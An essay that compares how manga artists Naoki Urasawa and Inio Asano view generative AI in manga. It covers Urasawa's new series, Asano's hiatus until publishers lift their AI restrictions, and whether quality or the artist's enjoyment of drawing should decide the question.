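In June 2026 Shogakukan announced that a new series by Urasawa, *Saigo no Manga Kyoshitsu* (*The Last Manga Classroom*), would begin on August 12 in *Big Comic Original Zokan*, a special edition of the magazine that ran *Pluto*. According to Loo's translation in *Monster's Naoki Urasawa to Launch New Manga Series on August 12*, the publisher asked what Urasawa was trying to do and what challenge he was taking on "in an era when AI does everything". scrmbl's *Naoki Urasawa launches new series about AI* (2026) and Popverse both word this as AI that "can do everything".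 The difference is small but relevant, because if AI merely can do everything, an artist can still choose to draw.

In advertising the new series, the magazine also wrote that the less convenient past had things that "sparkled because it took time to hone with two hands", and that people should go back to it now and then to realize this. Here the magazine, rather than Urasawa, was arguing that slow handwork makes the result better, whereas he said that the work is fun. The only comment on the new series that scrmbl credits to Urasawa himself is a post on X about how busy he would be, since he was already drawing *Asadora!*.

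English-language sites differ even on what the advertisement says. Its teaser image shows a character speaking, and Popverse translates the line as a question about a "must-have item", while scrmbl translates it as "That kind of thing will never die". If both are translating the same words, at least one translation is badly wrong.

Reports of the plot include details that are not in the announcement. Srivastava (2026), in *Legendary Creator Returns With a New Look At The Manga Perfect Story*, describes a story set in a world where AI is everything and expects another psychological thriller. The text that Loo translates names no setting, character or genre. Its question about what Urasawa will do could introduce a thriller, but would suit actual drawing lessons just as well.

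Srivastava also says the series is monthly, but Popverse is very probably right that the magazine comes out on the 12th of even-numbered months. The July issue appeared on June 12 and the September issue was due on August 12, and on the day of the announcement an editor at the magazine told readers to expect the full details in two months. On that schedule, no more than two instalments can have appeared by early December 2026, and the next issue is due on December 12. No review or description of a published chapter has been found, nor has any interview with Urasawa about the series, although Japanese ones may well exist. For now, the series is evidence that his publisher, and probably Urasawa himself, is thinking about AI, but it doesn't show what he has concluded.

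### Asano's case for using AI

In July 2026 Inio Asano, the artist of *Goodnight Punpun*, argued nearly the opposite on *Weekly Ochiai*, a talk show hosted by the media artist Yoichi Ochiai. His series *Mujina Into the Deep* is on hiatus until 2027, and according to Automaton's *Goodnight Punpun creator Inio Asano says the manga scene’s attitude towards AI*, he gave the restrictions on AI as one of several reasons for the hiatus.

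Asano's method is already very far from Urasawa's pen and ink. He makes more than 90% of the series' backgrounds himself with Blender, a 3D modelling program, and Unreal Engine, software for building video game worlds. He buys ready-made objects when he can and models the rest. He said AI could make the modelling much faster.

His main claim was that AI "drives up" quality by "a mile", so it might be best not to draw the manga now. He reasoned that if publishers suddenly lift the ban next year, a series drawn after that will be better than one drawn before, so he is "on standby in that sense". He did not say whether he would definitely use AI, or how much.

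The restriction may be a written rule or only a lack of permission. Asano called it a ban, but he also said that publishers are not in a position to say openly that they allow AI. He found it strange that being professionals is what keeps artists from using it. The Express Tribune's *Goodnight Punpun creator pauses current manga hoping industry AI rules change* (2026) adds that the publishers' reason is copyright. It also makes AI sound like the main cause of the hiatus, but Automaton and a Taiwanese report by 楊 (2026), *日漫畫家停更原因「等AI限制解除再來畫」...品質會提升很多*, both give several causes.

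On December 3, 2026, the news site MANGA Watch reported from the industry event IMART that editing and publishing departments increasingly use AI, while people in the business still argue about using it to create manga. The report's headline example was how to translate "dattebayo", the catchphrase of the ninja hero Naruto.

Asano doesn't want to leave everything to AI either. According to The Express Tribune, he thinks it suits viral content tailored to algorithms, and that people should concentrate on distinctive, moving stories that AI cannot authentically replicate. He would keep the story for the artist but accept AI help with the scenery, while Urasawa wants artists to do the shading as well.

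Urasawa's position lacks support from Tezuka's son, Macoto Tezka, who believes his father would have embraced generative AI (Sim, 2025, *Japan's Manga Artists Can't Ignore AI Anymore*). He can only guess, but he is better placed to do so than most people.

### The page or the hours spent on it

Asano and Urasawa do not appear to have been answering each other. Both could be right about the facts, since AI might greatly improve manga and also take away the part that Urasawa enjoys. They differ about what makes drawing worth doing. In his argument, Asano judges drawing by the finished page, while Urasawa values the hours spent at the desk for their own sake.

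To test Asano's claim about quality, an artist could make two versions of the same chapter in the same number of hours, one with AI and one without, and have readers compare them without knowing which was which. The hours need to be equal because AI might improve a manga mainly by leaving more time for everything else. Asano cited no such test. His opinion is worth something because he knows this kind of work extremely well, but "a mile" is an impression, and he did not say whether he meant the look of the backgrounds or the manga as a whole.

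Evidence could also show whether doing the work by hand changes what an artist makes. Asano had planned a modest story about a hopeless middle-aged man in a shopping street. Then he built the town in 3D, saw that it would suit a different kind of manga, and turned the series into an action story. If AI had built the town, he might have missed the idea. He might also have had it months earlier, because he may have changed his mind from seeing the town rather than from modelling it. If artists often get their best ideas from the slow parts of the job, even a reader who cares only about the finished page has a reason to want them to keep doing those parts.

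Suppose, though, that the pages were equally good with or without AI. No experiment could then show whether the artist's hours had mattered. A reader might reasonably say they hadn't, since the manga is the same, but it would be odd for an artist to say so, because those hours are most of a working life. Watanabe's list of reasons people go into anime includes wanting to draw, which is about the activity, and wanting to make good works, which is about the result. AI might help someone make good works but frustrate their wish to draw.

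### Whether his enjoyment is a reason for anyone else

Urasawa is the authority on his own tastes, which are the subject of the second half of his remark, where he says "me". The first half, where he says "we", is a claim about manga artists in general, and it could be false. A survey could test it by asking artists which tasks they would hand over. Their behavior would be better evidence, such as which jobs they pass to assistants as soon as they can afford to hire any.

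Some manga artists clearly want help. The creator of the AI-drawn manga *Cyberpunk: Peach John*, who writes as rootport (2023), described an industry in which one artist usually carries a whole series, all-nighters before deadlines are common, and young artists often fall ill or even die. Good assistants are scarce, and beginners without money struggle to hire them. rootport argued that AI could relieve much of this and leave more time for creative work such as research and story development. An artist who sees those as the creative part of the job loses little by handing over the shading. rootport had an interest in defending AI manga, but the point about money is hard to dismiss. Urasawa has two assistants and enough standing to refuse things. He did not allow digital sales of his manga until 2021, and according to scrmbl, he then asked for a mark at the front of each e-book encouraging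 people to read it in landscape format.

His enjoyment is therefore a good reason for him to draw by hand, but it is a reason for others only if they enjoy the same things. In the quoted remark, he doesn't call for a ban or tell other artists what to do. If each artist could choose, Asano could generate his streets with AI and Urasawa could go on shading his own.

Competition might not leave them that choice. If AI lets some artists deliver more pages, editors may come to expect that pace from everyone, and an artist who wants to draw by hand could lose a place in the magazine. A shared restriction would then protect the option of drawing by hand, which artists could not do individually. This is the best argument for turning a taste like Urasawa's into a rule, though he is not known to have made it. It depends on a prediction that could be checked by tracking deadlines and page counts at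 any magazine that permits AI. Even if the prediction came true, publishers would still have to weigh the pleasure of artists like Urasawa against the better manga that Asano thinks he could make.
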